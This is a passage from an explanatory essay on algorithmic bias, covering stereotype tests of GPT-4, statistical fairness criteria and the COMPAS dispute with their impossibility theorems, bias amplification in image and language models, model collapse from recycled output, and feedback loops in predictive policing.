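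This test has an obvious weakness. A model that has to put one of two labels beside "physics" may fall back on a stereotype because it has no other information. A model also needs to know a stereotype to recognise it in somebody's writing, and Bai and colleagues accept that a model with no such associations might not be desirable. Their second test is more worrying because the model had to make decisions. It wrote short profiles of two people and then recommended who should do what. It tended to suggest that Ben lead a workshop on management and Julia one on weddings, and to recommend white candidates for executive jobs and Black candidates for secretarial ones. These decisions were less biased than the word associations, but GPT-4's answers to the two tests were correlated. The decision tasks closely copied the word lists, which probably made the link look stronger than it would be in ordinary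 use.

GPT-4 was also much less biased when asked about one person at a time, and it said yes to a female student studying science 91 per cent of the time. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect with tweets that express the same thing in two dialects. Models showed more bias when they compared the two tweets than when they rated each separately. Bai and colleagues suggest that post-training may contribute, since it often relies on people choosing the better of two answers, but they didn't test this. As a simple precaution, a recruiter could ask a model to score each applicant alone. The section "Whether replacing human deciders reduces bias" discusses whether hiring software discriminates when it reads full applications.

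### Whether bias is only a data problem

In June 2020, people testing a Duke University program that sharpened blurred faces gave it a blurred photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased. He said the same program would make everyone look African if it were trained on pictures from Senegal. Gebru, by then at Google, replied that the harms of machine learning could not be blamed on biased datasets alone, and that researchers had been explaining this for years. LeCun answered that he had meant only this program, that bias has other sources too, and that bias matters far more in a product than in an academic paper.

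LeCun was probably right that different training pictures would have produced different faces, but a different design could also have changed the result. Many sharp faces shrink to the same blurred image, and the program displayed just one of them. Showing twenty varied faces would have made it clear that each one was a guess.

Sara Hooker developed the case against LeCun's first remark in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021). She argued that engineers' choices, as well as the data, affect which patterns a model keeps. One of her examples is compression, in which engineers remove or simplify a model's weights so that it can run on a phone. Compression may sharply reduce accuracy on rare kinds of case while hardly changing overall accuracy. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time for every group, and 5 per cent of the test cases come from a minority. If compression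 cuts accuracy for the minority to 70 per cent and leaves it unchanged for everyone else, overall accuracy falls only from 90 to 89 per cent. Some privacy methods have a similar effect because they limit how much any single record can influence the model, and a small group has few records to make up for that.

Hooker's point fits the evidence from face recognition. The Federation of American Scientists compared successive algorithms from the same companies and found that some companies had greatly reduced the ratio between groups' error rates within two or three years. Others had not, and for some the ratio had grown. Because the companies keep their training data secret, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better pictures and how much from better design.

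Obermeyer's case is hard to classify. The cost records were accurate, and the model fitted them well. One could still call the choice of cost a data problem, but only if "data" includes the decision about what to predict, and collecting more records would not have helped.

Gebru's objection also covered how people use a system once it is built. Between 2012 and 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. As the Federation describes it, the company filled its gallery with poor-quality photographs, barely trained its staff and installed the system mainly in disproportionately non-white neighbourhoods. Employees followed, searched and expelled innocent customers, and one of those they searched was an 11-year-old girl. Even with equal error rates for every group, the false alarms would have affected mostly people who lived near those shops.

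## Why statistical standards of fairness conflict

A company that has replaced a bad sample or label still needs to check whether its model now treats people fairly. The usual check compares statistics for different groups, which outsiders can calculate without seeing how the model works. But a model that treats two groups equally by one statistic will often treat them unequally by another.

### What an auditor can compare

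Suppose a program flags some defendants as likely to reoffend. True positives (TP) are people it flagged who did reoffend, and false positives (FP) are people it flagged who did not. False negatives (FN) are reoffenders it missed, and true negatives (TN) are the remaining people, whom it was right not to flag. The most common fairness criteria require one or more of these quantities to be the same in every group:

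| Quantity | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of the group that the program flags | (TP + FP) / everyone |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of non-reoffenders that it flags | FP / (FP + TN) |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | Share of reoffenders that it misses | FN / (FN + TP) |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged people who reoffend | TP / (TP + FP) |

Many programs return a score instead of a flag. Calibration within groups is the version of equal predictive value for scores. It requires that, among people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70 per cent go on to reoffend, and likewise for every other score. If *Y* = 1 means that someone reoffends, *S* is the score and *G* is the group, then for every score *s* and group *g*:

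P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = *g*) = *s*

These criteria matter to different people. A judge who reads that a defendant is high risk needs to know how often such warnings are right, and would be misled if that rate differed by race. A defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the false-positive rate, the chance that such a person is flagged as high risk anyway. Equal selection rates make more sense for jobs than for crime, because if one group really did reoffend more often, even a program that predicted everyone's behaviour perfectly would flag a larger share of its members. The four-fifths rule in American employment law, discussed in "Whether replacing human deciders reduces bias", is based on selection rates.

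### The dispute over COMPAS

Some American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It gives scores from 1 to 10, based on a questionnaire that covers prior arrests, employment and drug use but not race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of bias against Black people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. They counted any score above 4 as a flag for higher risk.

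| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positives | 805 | 349 |
| False negatives | 532 | 461 |
| True negatives | 990 | 1,139 |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its flags were about equally reliable for both groups, as the last row shows. Other critics of ProPublica found that the scores were also roughly calibrated. Both sides' numbers were correct, but ProPublica judged fairness by equal error rates and Northpointe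 by equal predictive value.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error in ProPublica's data had inflated the share of reoffenders from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent, though it had little effect on the error rates. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that large gaps in the error rates remained at a cutoff of 7, rather than the cutoff of 4 that some critics thought too low. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

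### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova also showed that COMPAS could not have had equal error rates in both groups if its flags were equally reliable for both. This follows from the definitions. In a group of *N* people, a share *p*, called the base rate, reoffend.

1. The number of reoffenders is *pN*. The program misses a share FNR of them, so it correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR).
2. If a share PPV of all flags are correct, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false flags for each correct one. The number of false positives is therefore *pN* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
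3. Dividing this by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but *p* is not, the false-positive rates have to differ (unless no flag is ever wrong or the program catches nobody). Suppose each group has 1,000 people, PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
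|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 210 |
| False flags | 150 | 90 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 13% |

If a program misses the same share of reoffenders in two groups of equal size, and the same share of its flags is correct in each, it will wrongly flag a larger share of non-reoffenders in the group that reoffends more. That group has more correct flags, and therefore more false ones, but fewer non-reoffenders. In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If the program had missed 37 per cent of reoffenders in each group, and 61 per cent of its flags had been correct in each, it would still have wrongly flagged about 42 per cent of Black non-reoffenders and 26 per cent of white non-reoffenders.

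The developer can choose which inequality to accept. Lowering group 1's false-positive rate to 13 per cent without changing its PPV would mean missing 350 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 150. The program could instead have a false-positive rate of 20 per cent and a false-negative rate of 30 per cent in both groups. About 78 per cent of flagged people in group 1 would then reoffend, but only 60 per cent in group 2. Chouldechova thinks this second option may sometimes be best. A developer could achieve it by setting a different cutoff for each group, although the law may forbid this when the groups are races.

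### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. A scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the method predicts perfectly.

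There is a short proof, close to one by Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*. Let *x* be the average score of reoffenders and *y* the average score of everyone else, both the same in the two groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so:

*p*₁ = *p*₁*x* + (1 − *p*₁)*y*

*p*₂ = *p*₂*x* + (1 − *p*₂)*y*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *p*₁ − *p*₂ = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*x* − *y*). If the base rates differ, *x* − *y* must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every reoffender must score 1 and everyone else 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the program can also meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but such scores would be useless for telling people apart.

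Equal selection rates conflict with the other criteria too. A program with the same error rates in both groups flags a share *p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)FPR of each group, where *p* is that group's base rate. If the base rates differ, these shares can be equal only when 1 − FNR equals FPR, which means the program is as likely to flag a non-reoffender as a reoffender. Smola and Smola note that researchers found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s while trying to define fairness for educational and employment tests.

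### Settling for nearly equal

In practice, few people would insist that error rates match exactly. Suppose two groups have base rates of 50 and 40 per cent, and an auditor will accept differences of up to 5 percentage points in each measure. If PPV is 72.5 per cent in the first group and 67.5 per cent in the second, and FNR is 32.5 and 27.5 per cent, the false-positive rates are 25.6 and 23.3 per cent, so all three differences are within the limit. If the second group's base rate were 30 per cent instead, the same PPVs and FNRs would leave the false-positive rates almost 11 points apart.

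In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) calculated how often such combinations exist. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many whenever base rates differed by less than 20 points. They then looked for suitable groups of people to flag in five real datasets. When predicting who had a job in New York, they could meet the criteria for men and women no matter how many people they flagged. For a German exam in Ukraine, where the outcome's base rate was 27 per cent in rural areas and 9 per cent in towns, they found no solution.

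The search used the real outcomes, so it showed that an acceptable set of people existed, but not that a model could have picked them out in advance from the available inputs. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that nearly meeting their three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The two results are compatible, since a 10-point gap in base rates is fairly small if the tolerance is 5 points.

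Other researchers apply one criterion to scores and another to the decisions based on them. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) and *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) both describe work by Reich and Vijaykumar, who showed that calibrated scores can sometimes lead to yes-or-no decisions with equal error rates. A court might like this arrangement, but Chouldechova's identity still applies to the decisions. If base rates differ and error rates are equal, a flag can't be equally reliable in both groups.

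### What the theorem means for neutrality

Some scholars have concluded that neutral prediction is impossible. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson wrote in 2019 that "Race neutrality is not attainable". If neutrality means treating groups equally by all these measures, she is right, except in the two special cases. The proofs don't depend on how anyone arrives at a score, so going back from software to judges' own judgement would not avoid the conflict.

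Someone must then decide which criterion matters most, and that decision cannot be derived mathematically. It depends partly on what the prediction is for. If each flag added 12 months in jail, then at the false-positive rates in the COMPAS data, Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend on average about two and a half months longer in jail than white defendants who did not reoffend. That is a strong reason to care about false positives. In a program that offers tutoring to struggling pupils, false negatives would matter more, because pupils who need help would miss out. As with the threshold for acting on a pollutant, the decision depends on how much harm each kind of error does, but here people must also decide how to divide that harm between groups.

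A longer list of criteria would not remove the need for judgement. Smola and Smola proved that if two groups' data differ in any way, a model can satisfy every criterion on a finite list and still violate one that isn't on it. But that criterion may have no moral importance. For example, two groups might have the same average age but different numbers of very old people.

### Coins, rooms and people

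Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), denies that the theorems reveal a moral dilemma at all. He argues that most of these criteria are not necessary for fairness. In his example, every person receives a coin at random. Each coin has a label giving its true chance of landing heads, and the people then go at random into one of two rooms. A program reads each label, reports it as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No better method exists, and nobody's room affects the prediction. Suppose the tosses come out exactly as often as the labels suggest:

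| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The program violates every criterion in the table, even though the base rates are equal. It makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are closer to 50–50, and so harder to predict. Since the program is plainly fair, Hedden concludes that fairness doesn't require any of these criteria. The example counts against Northpointe as well as ProPublica, because the program violates equal predictive value as well as equal error rates. Of the eleven criteria he considers, he rejects all but calibration.

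Hedden's claim is only about predictions, so a court can still use a fair prediction unfairly. He accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence that something is wrong, and he doubts that calibration is enough for fairness. Suppose 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another would repay a loan, and a bank gives everyone in the first group a score of 0.8 and everyone in the second 0.6. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but the bank has ignored everything about its applicants except their group.

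Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that a coin's label describes that coin alone, and that someone could establish its chance of heads by tossing it many times. A court has to rely on what similar people did, because it cannot release the same defendant repeatedly to see what happens. Viganò and colleagues think people have some claim to be treated as individuals, so predictions based on others may need to meet further conditions, such as equal error rates, to be fair.

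Hedden had partly anticipated this reply. He also imagined assigning real people, with ordinary predictions about crime or debt, to the two rooms at random. The error rates could again differ between the rooms, though nobody would have suffered because of their room. Hedden agrees, however, that race affects people's circumstances and has been a basis for oppression. A defender of equal error rates could therefore restrict the requirement to groups such as races. Hedden's example refutes the claim that unequal error rates are unfair between any two groups, but it does not settle whether they are unfair between Black and white defendants.

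Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticises calibration, the criterion that Hedden does not reject. Hu disputes the common defence that a calibrated score means the same thing whatever a person's group, because everyone belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, a program calibrated by race and by age but not by sex gives Emily, a white woman aged 20, a score of 8 out of 10. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs for 80 per cent of white people and 80 per cent of 20-year-olds, but for 67.5 per cent of women and 70 per cent of white women aged 20. Calibration by race does not establish which figure a judge should use for Emily, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group.

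COMPAS had this fault. ProPublica found that 61.2 per cent of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5 per cent of women. A judge who took the rating at face value would have treated many women as more dangerous than they were. Hu's argument weakens the case that calibration by race guarantees fair treatment for individuals. Calibration still has some value, though, since a known difference between men and women is a good reason to correct the scores.

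The philosopher Benjamin Eva has proposed base rate tracking, a weaker requirement than calibration, under which two groups' average scores should differ by exactly as much as their base rates. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that this requirement is also incompatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. The short proof above also works for base rate tracking, because its subtraction step uses only the difference between the groups' average scores.

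### When the recorded base rates are wrong

All these comparisons treat the recorded outcomes as correct. ProPublica and Northpointe wanted to know who had committed another crime, but the records show only who was arrested. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which the police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Many people recorded as non-reoffenders may therefore have reoffended without being caught, and the police may catch offenders from one group more often than from another. The section "How decisions create data that seem to confirm them" explains how that can happen.

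Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 500 reoffenders, and a program flags 350 of the reoffenders and 150 of the others in each group. The program treats both groups equally by every measure in this section. Now suppose the police arrest 80 per cent of reoffenders in the first group and 40 per cent in the second, whether or not the program flagged them.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
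| True base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Recorded base rate | 40% | 20% |
| True predictive value | 70% | 70% |
| Recorded predictive value | 56% | 28% |

An auditor with only the arrest records would conclude that a flag was twice as reliable in group 1, and might advise the developer to raise group 1's scores or lower group 2's. Following that advice would make a fair program unfair. In the COMPAS case, nobody knows how much of the recorded 12-percentage-point gap reflects differences in crime and how much reflects differences in arrests. If the true base rates were closer together, the criteria would conflict less than the published figures suggest, but no one could confirm this from the arrest records alone.

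## How a model can exaggerate the skew in its data

A model trained on skewed data will usually reproduce the skew. Sometimes its output is even more skewed than the data, which researchers call bias amplification. Suppose 67 per cent of the cooks in a set of training pictures are women. A program that labels 67 per cent of the cooks in similar new pictures as women has copied the skew, while one that labels 84 per cent as women has amplified it. The model that scored applicants by district and doubled the gap between two groups also amplified a skew. A developer can sometimes remove amplification by moving a threshold, but can remove a copied skew only by changing the data or overriding what the model learned from them.

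### Why the likeliest answer comes up too often

Suppose a program must label the cook in each of 100 pictures as a man or a woman, but the pictures are so blurred that they show only that someone is cooking. In its training data, 67 of every 100 cooks were women, so "woman" is the most likely answer for every picture. A program that must give the most likely answer will label all 100 cooks as women. A program that picks labels at random, with a 67 per cent chance of "woman", will label about 67 of them as women and preserve the original ratio.

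The program that exaggerates also makes fewer mistakes. If 67 of the 100 new cooks are women, it labels 67 cooks correctly. The program that guesses "woman" at random 67% of the time is right with probability (0.67 × 0.67) + (0.33 × 0.33), or about 56 times in 100. A developer who cares only about accuracy will therefore prefer the program that exaggerates. Clearer pictures would reduce the exaggeration. If half of them were clear enough to label correctly, the program would label about 33.5 of those 50 cooks as women, along with all 50 in the blurred pictures, for a total of 83.5 instead of 100. If all the pictures were clear, it could label every cook correctly and would not exaggerate the skew.

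A language model draws each word from a set of probabilities, so it could in principle preserve the ratios it learned. But developers often adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the only two possible words have probabilities of 67 and 33 per cent, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 raises the more likely word to 80 per cent, and a temperature of 0.2 raises it to 97 per cent.

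### Measuring amplification in labelled pictures

In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Zhao, Wang and colleagues first measured amplification in programs that give a picture several labels at once. They used one collection of pictures with labels for 212 activities and another with labels for 66 kinds of object. The programs learned which labels tend to occur together, which can help when a picture is unclear. For example, a spatula is easier to identify in a picture of someone cooking. But the programs also learned which activities and objects tend to appear with women or men.

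Women were 67 per cent of the cooks in the training pictures and 84 per cent in the program's predictions. Cooking was an extreme case of this amplification, which averaged 5 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects. Fewer than half of the activities showed any. The effect was larger where the training data were very uneven. Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the predictions for a whole batch of pictures together, to keep the ratio of men to women for each label close to the training ratio. This removed 40 to 48 per cent of the average amplification and hardly affected accuracy.

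A simpler correction worked better for the objects. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that the program labelled 75.6 per cent of the pictures "man" when only 71.2 per cent showed men. They moved the threshold for that label until the totals matched, and the average amplification fell from 4 points to 0.1, so almost all of the average had come from one badly placed threshold. Zhao and colleagues' own correction had reduced the average only to 2.1.

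Wang and Russakovsky also faulted the original measure because it doesn't show whether a man in a picture makes a program more likely to report a keyboard, or a keyboard makes it more likely to report a man. Men appeared in 70 per cent of the training pictures with keyboards, but the program reported men in 83 per cent of the pictures where it reported keyboards. It reported keyboards less often than it should have in pictures of men. The problem was that it reported men too often when there was a keyboard, so retraining it to recognise keyboards would not have helped.

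The original measure could also get the direction of a bias wrong. Men appeared in 56 per cent of the pictures with ovens, so the measure treated ovens as male. But men were about 71 per cent of all the people in the collection, so ovens were associated with women. When the program strengthened that association, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement gives separate figures for amplification from sex to activity and from activity to sex. Suppose 75 per cent of the women and 25 per cent of the men in a set of pictures are painting, but a program reports that 90 per cent of the women and 15 per cent of the men are. Both changes strengthen the existing association, by 15 and 10 points, so the amplification from sex to activity is their average, 12.5 points. A change that weakened the association would count as negative.

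A program can score zero on this measure and still be unfair, because the measure ignores bias the program merely copies from its data. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in COMPAS at nearly every threshold, despite the large gap between Black and white defendants' false-positive rates.

### Easy cues and limited models

It is hard to tell from real pictures what causes amplification, because sex, clothing and surroundings all vary together. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, therefore created artificial groups. They took standard collections of small pictures, divided the kinds of object at random into two classes, and inverted some of the pictures. Inversion was unrelated to what a picture showed, and they could choose its rate in each class. In one experiment they inverted 20 per cent of the first class and 80 per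 cent of the second.

A model that relied only on inversion would put every inverted picture in the second class, although a fifth of them belong in the first. The trained models did something like this early on, when amplification was strongest. They quickly became accurate on pictures that fitted the pattern but did badly on the others. As training continued, they made more use of the objects themselves, and amplification fell.

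Hall and colleagues then swapped the tasks, so that the models had to detect inversion and the object became the misleading clue. This time the models weakened the bias early in training. In another experiment, the researchers blended two pictures, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. The models amplified the bias mainly when the group was easier to see than the class. A hiring model might do the same if an applicant's sex were obvious from the file and ability were hard to judge, though Hall and colleagues tested only pictures with two classes and two groups.

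Amplification also depended on the model's size. Small models amplified bias a lot, probably because they could learn only the easiest cues. Amplification was lowest at a middle size and rose again in the largest models, which could use the group as extra evidence to become more confident. The most accurate setting differed slightly from the one with the least amplification, so developers may have to accept some loss in one to improve the other.

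### Comparing like with like

All these experiments compared a model's output with similar labelled pictures. This comparison is harder for a system that generates pictures from a written prompt. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public training data. They put each of 62 occupations into four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 pictures from each resulting prompt. They then compared the generated pictures with training pictures whose captions mentioned the same occupation.

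The study measured amplification as how much further the generated pictures were from an equal split between the sexes than the training pictures. Women were 25 per cent of the engineers in the training pictures and 10 per cent of those in the generated ones. These figures are 25 and 40 points from an equal split, so the amplification was 15 points. The average across occupations and prompts was 12.6 points.

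But the captions were unlike the prompts. People are more likely to mention someone's sex when it is unusual for the job. Captions specified the sex of 68 per cent of the female mechanics but only 30 per cent of the male ones. Among engineers, women were 40 per cent of those whose captions mentioned sex and 10 per cent of the rest. The prompt didn't mention sex either, so a generator that produced 10 per cent women was copying the captions most like its prompt. Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions that matched the prompts more closely:

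| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those without words for sex | 8.66 |
| Those worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Those that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
| Any, with the captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates the generator's amplification, because a caption like "young female mechanic" specifies which sex to draw. For captions without such words, the figure was 2.05. Even with the closest matching, amplification was 8.7 points for prompts that asked for "a portrait photo". So the generator may have amplified bias somewhat, but much less than the first comparison suggested. This makes little difference to a user who types "engineer" and sees nine men for every woman, but a developer might do more good by rewriting captions than by changing the model.

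To show amplification, researchers therefore need to compare a model with a matched baseline of training examples that resemble the test inputs. Other baselines can be useful, but they measure different things. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. By one of their measures, its bias was 13.7 points greater than it would be with an equal split between "he" and "she", and 3.7 points greater than in Wikipedia, which was part of its training data. Compared with American employment statistics, it showed no amplification.

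### A recent claim about human bias

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that cleaner data will not be enough to fix language models. One reason they give is that studies typically find biases in the output "exaggerated relative to the training data and the humans who produced it". They cite five studies, but the baselines in those studies seem to support only the comparison with humans.

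Marin-Llobet and colleagues place two of the five studies, one on moral decisions and one on cognitive dissonance, in a group that compares models with human data. They say that the third, Hofmann's work on dialect, found stereotypes more negative than any that people now willingly express. The fourth, by Bianchi and colleagues, tested image generators. Seshadri and colleagues say that it compared the generators with real-world statistics and did not examine the training data. The fifth is about judging character from faces. Marin-Llobet and colleagues don't mention its baseline, though its title likens the models to humans.

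A model can be more biased than people without exaggerating the skew in its data. Suppose 60 out of 100 volunteers choose the first of two options in a dilemma, and a model chooses it every time. The model may have exaggerated a 60 per cent tendency in its data, as in the cooking example. But it may also have learned from text in which nearly everyone chose the first option, since people who write about a dilemma may differ from people who volunteer for experiments. Comparing the model with volunteers can't show which explanation is right.

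Another study that Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite supports their conclusion better. In it, models developed biases toward invented social groups, even though the researchers had controlled the quality of the candidates and no stereotypes about these groups existed for the models to copy or amplify.

### Language models before and after post-training

The developers of the OLMo language models publish the training text, so researchers can compare the models with their data. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) counted words for men and women in sentences that mentioned any of 220 occupations. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with words for women. On average, occupations were 25 percentage points from an equal split in the training text and 35 points from one in the output of the base model (the version before post-training), equivalent to going from 75 men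 in 100 to 85.

Thaler and colleagues compared ordinary sentences from the training text with the model's continuations of prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...". They did not match the sentences to the prompts, so some of the apparent amplification, a 10-point difference, could have the same cause as in Seshadri's first comparison. Temperature is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because changing how the model drew its words had little effect on the results.

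Other evidence suggests that models copy much of the bias early in training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of language models. In one small OLMo model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose fastest during the first 7 per cent of pre-training, while the model was also learning ordinary language. The preference was stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training text. But the data didn't fully determine the bias, because scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points across ten models that the team trained identically except for the random numbers used.

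Yahia and colleagues found that post-training changed these preferences only slightly. It had a larger effect when models wrote stories. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked four successive versions of an OLMo 3 model for stories about workers without specifying their sex. After the first, second and third stages of post-training, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times those for the base model. If the base model had written about women in half its stories, the final version would have done so in about 76 per cent.

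The examples used in the first of these stages do not explain the change. Words for women were only 7.7 per cent more common than words for men, and most mentions of the occupations referred to men. Post-training had added a general tendency to write about women on top of the old stereotypes about jobs, so carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women.

A model can also favour typical answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that people who rate answers tend to prefer those the base model already considered likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If the more common of two answers started with a 67 per cent share and training on such ratings doubled its odds, its share would rise to 80 per cent, and a second round with the same effect would raise it to 89. *On the Algorithmic Bias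 of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) warns that, in an extreme case, a standard method of training on preferences could make a model discard minority opinions completely.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports a finding by Liu that, after such training, for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in the TruthfulQA test, a model's repeated answers to the same question all meant the same thing. TruthfulQA tests facts, so a model should give the same answer every time if that answer is right. The loss of variety matters more for questions with many good answers, where *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes models concentrating on the most common answers and neglecting others that are just as valid. But models do not always lose variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found some models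 whose output was too varied, and the stories in Gadhia's experiment mostly became more varied after post-training.

### Training on what other models made

Text and pictures made by models now end up in the training data of later models, sometimes deliberately. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) points out that generative models generally fail to capture all the variety in their data, even if the data represent the world perfectly. If each model learns from the output of the one before, these losses can accumulate, and researchers call the resulting decline model collapse.

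A rare view can disappear by chance when a model learns from text written by an earlier model. Suppose 1 in 100 of the earlier model's documents expresses a minority view, and the new model learns from 100 of them. The probability that none of the 100 expresses the view is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The new model would then have no examples of the view to learn from, and neither would its successors unless someone added other text. A larger training set makes losing this view less likely, but much rarer views can still disappear. A view found in one document in a billion has the same 37 per cent chance of being absent from a set of a billion documents.

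A slight preference for common answers has a more predictable effect. Suppose each model learns the exact proportions in its training text but writes at a temperature of 0.9. The table shows how often a view found in 1 per cent of human documents would appear in the output of five successive models. In the second column, each model after the first learns only from its predecessor's text. In the third, half of each later model's training text is the original human text.

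| Model | Trained on its predecessor's text | Trained on half human text |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| Second | 0.34% | 0.47% |
| Third | 0.18% | 0.43% |
| Fourth | 0.09% | 0.41% |
| Fifth | 0.04% | 0.41% |

Without human text, the minority view almost vanishes, although no single model changes the proportions much. Meanwhile, a view held by 67 per cent would grow to 77 per cent. Keeping the human text doesn't restore the minority view to 1 per cent, but it stops the decline at about 0.4 per cent, because each new model also trains on the original examples. These figures follow from the assumptions, and real developers also filter their data and choose what to add.

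Those choices can increase a skew or reduce it. A fairly small number of documents can create a habit. In work described in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring pattern in one model's fiction, involving lighthouses and the name Elias, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. But model-made data can also reduce a skew. Developers trained one version of OLMo on pairs of answers distilled from other models, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Thaler and colleagues found that the imbalance between words for men and women averaged 12.8 per cent in the preferred answers and 20.4 per cent in the rejected ones. They think this helps to explain why that version wrote about women more often than the base model did.

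Marin-Llobet and colleagues expect biases to compound from one model to the next. This is partly because people adopt a model's biases (see "Whether replacing human deciders reduces bias" for the evidence), and their decisions then enter later training data. They also say that many biases have been growing with each new generation of models. This trend alone cannot show that recycled model output is the cause, because new models also differ from old ones in size, design and post-training. A fair test would be to train otherwise identical models on different shares of recycled text and compare their biases.

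## How decisions create data that seem to confirm them

A language model that trains on an earlier model's text is part of a feedback loop, a process in which a system's outputs alter the data it later learns from or acts on. Decisions about people can start such loops too. Police find much of the crime they record in the places they patrol, and a bank only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. Both collect plenty of data about the places or people they chose and little about the rest, so their records can seem to confirm a mistaken belief.

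### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police records list 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second. The gap might be due to chance or to where officers used to spend their time. The police department then buys software that sends all patrols to whichever district has more recorded incidents. Patrols would find ten incidents a day in either district, but nobody records incidents in a district without patrols.

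| Time since the start | District 1 | District 2 | District 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 day | 70 | 40 | 64% |
| 10 days | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 30 days | 360 | 40 | 90% |

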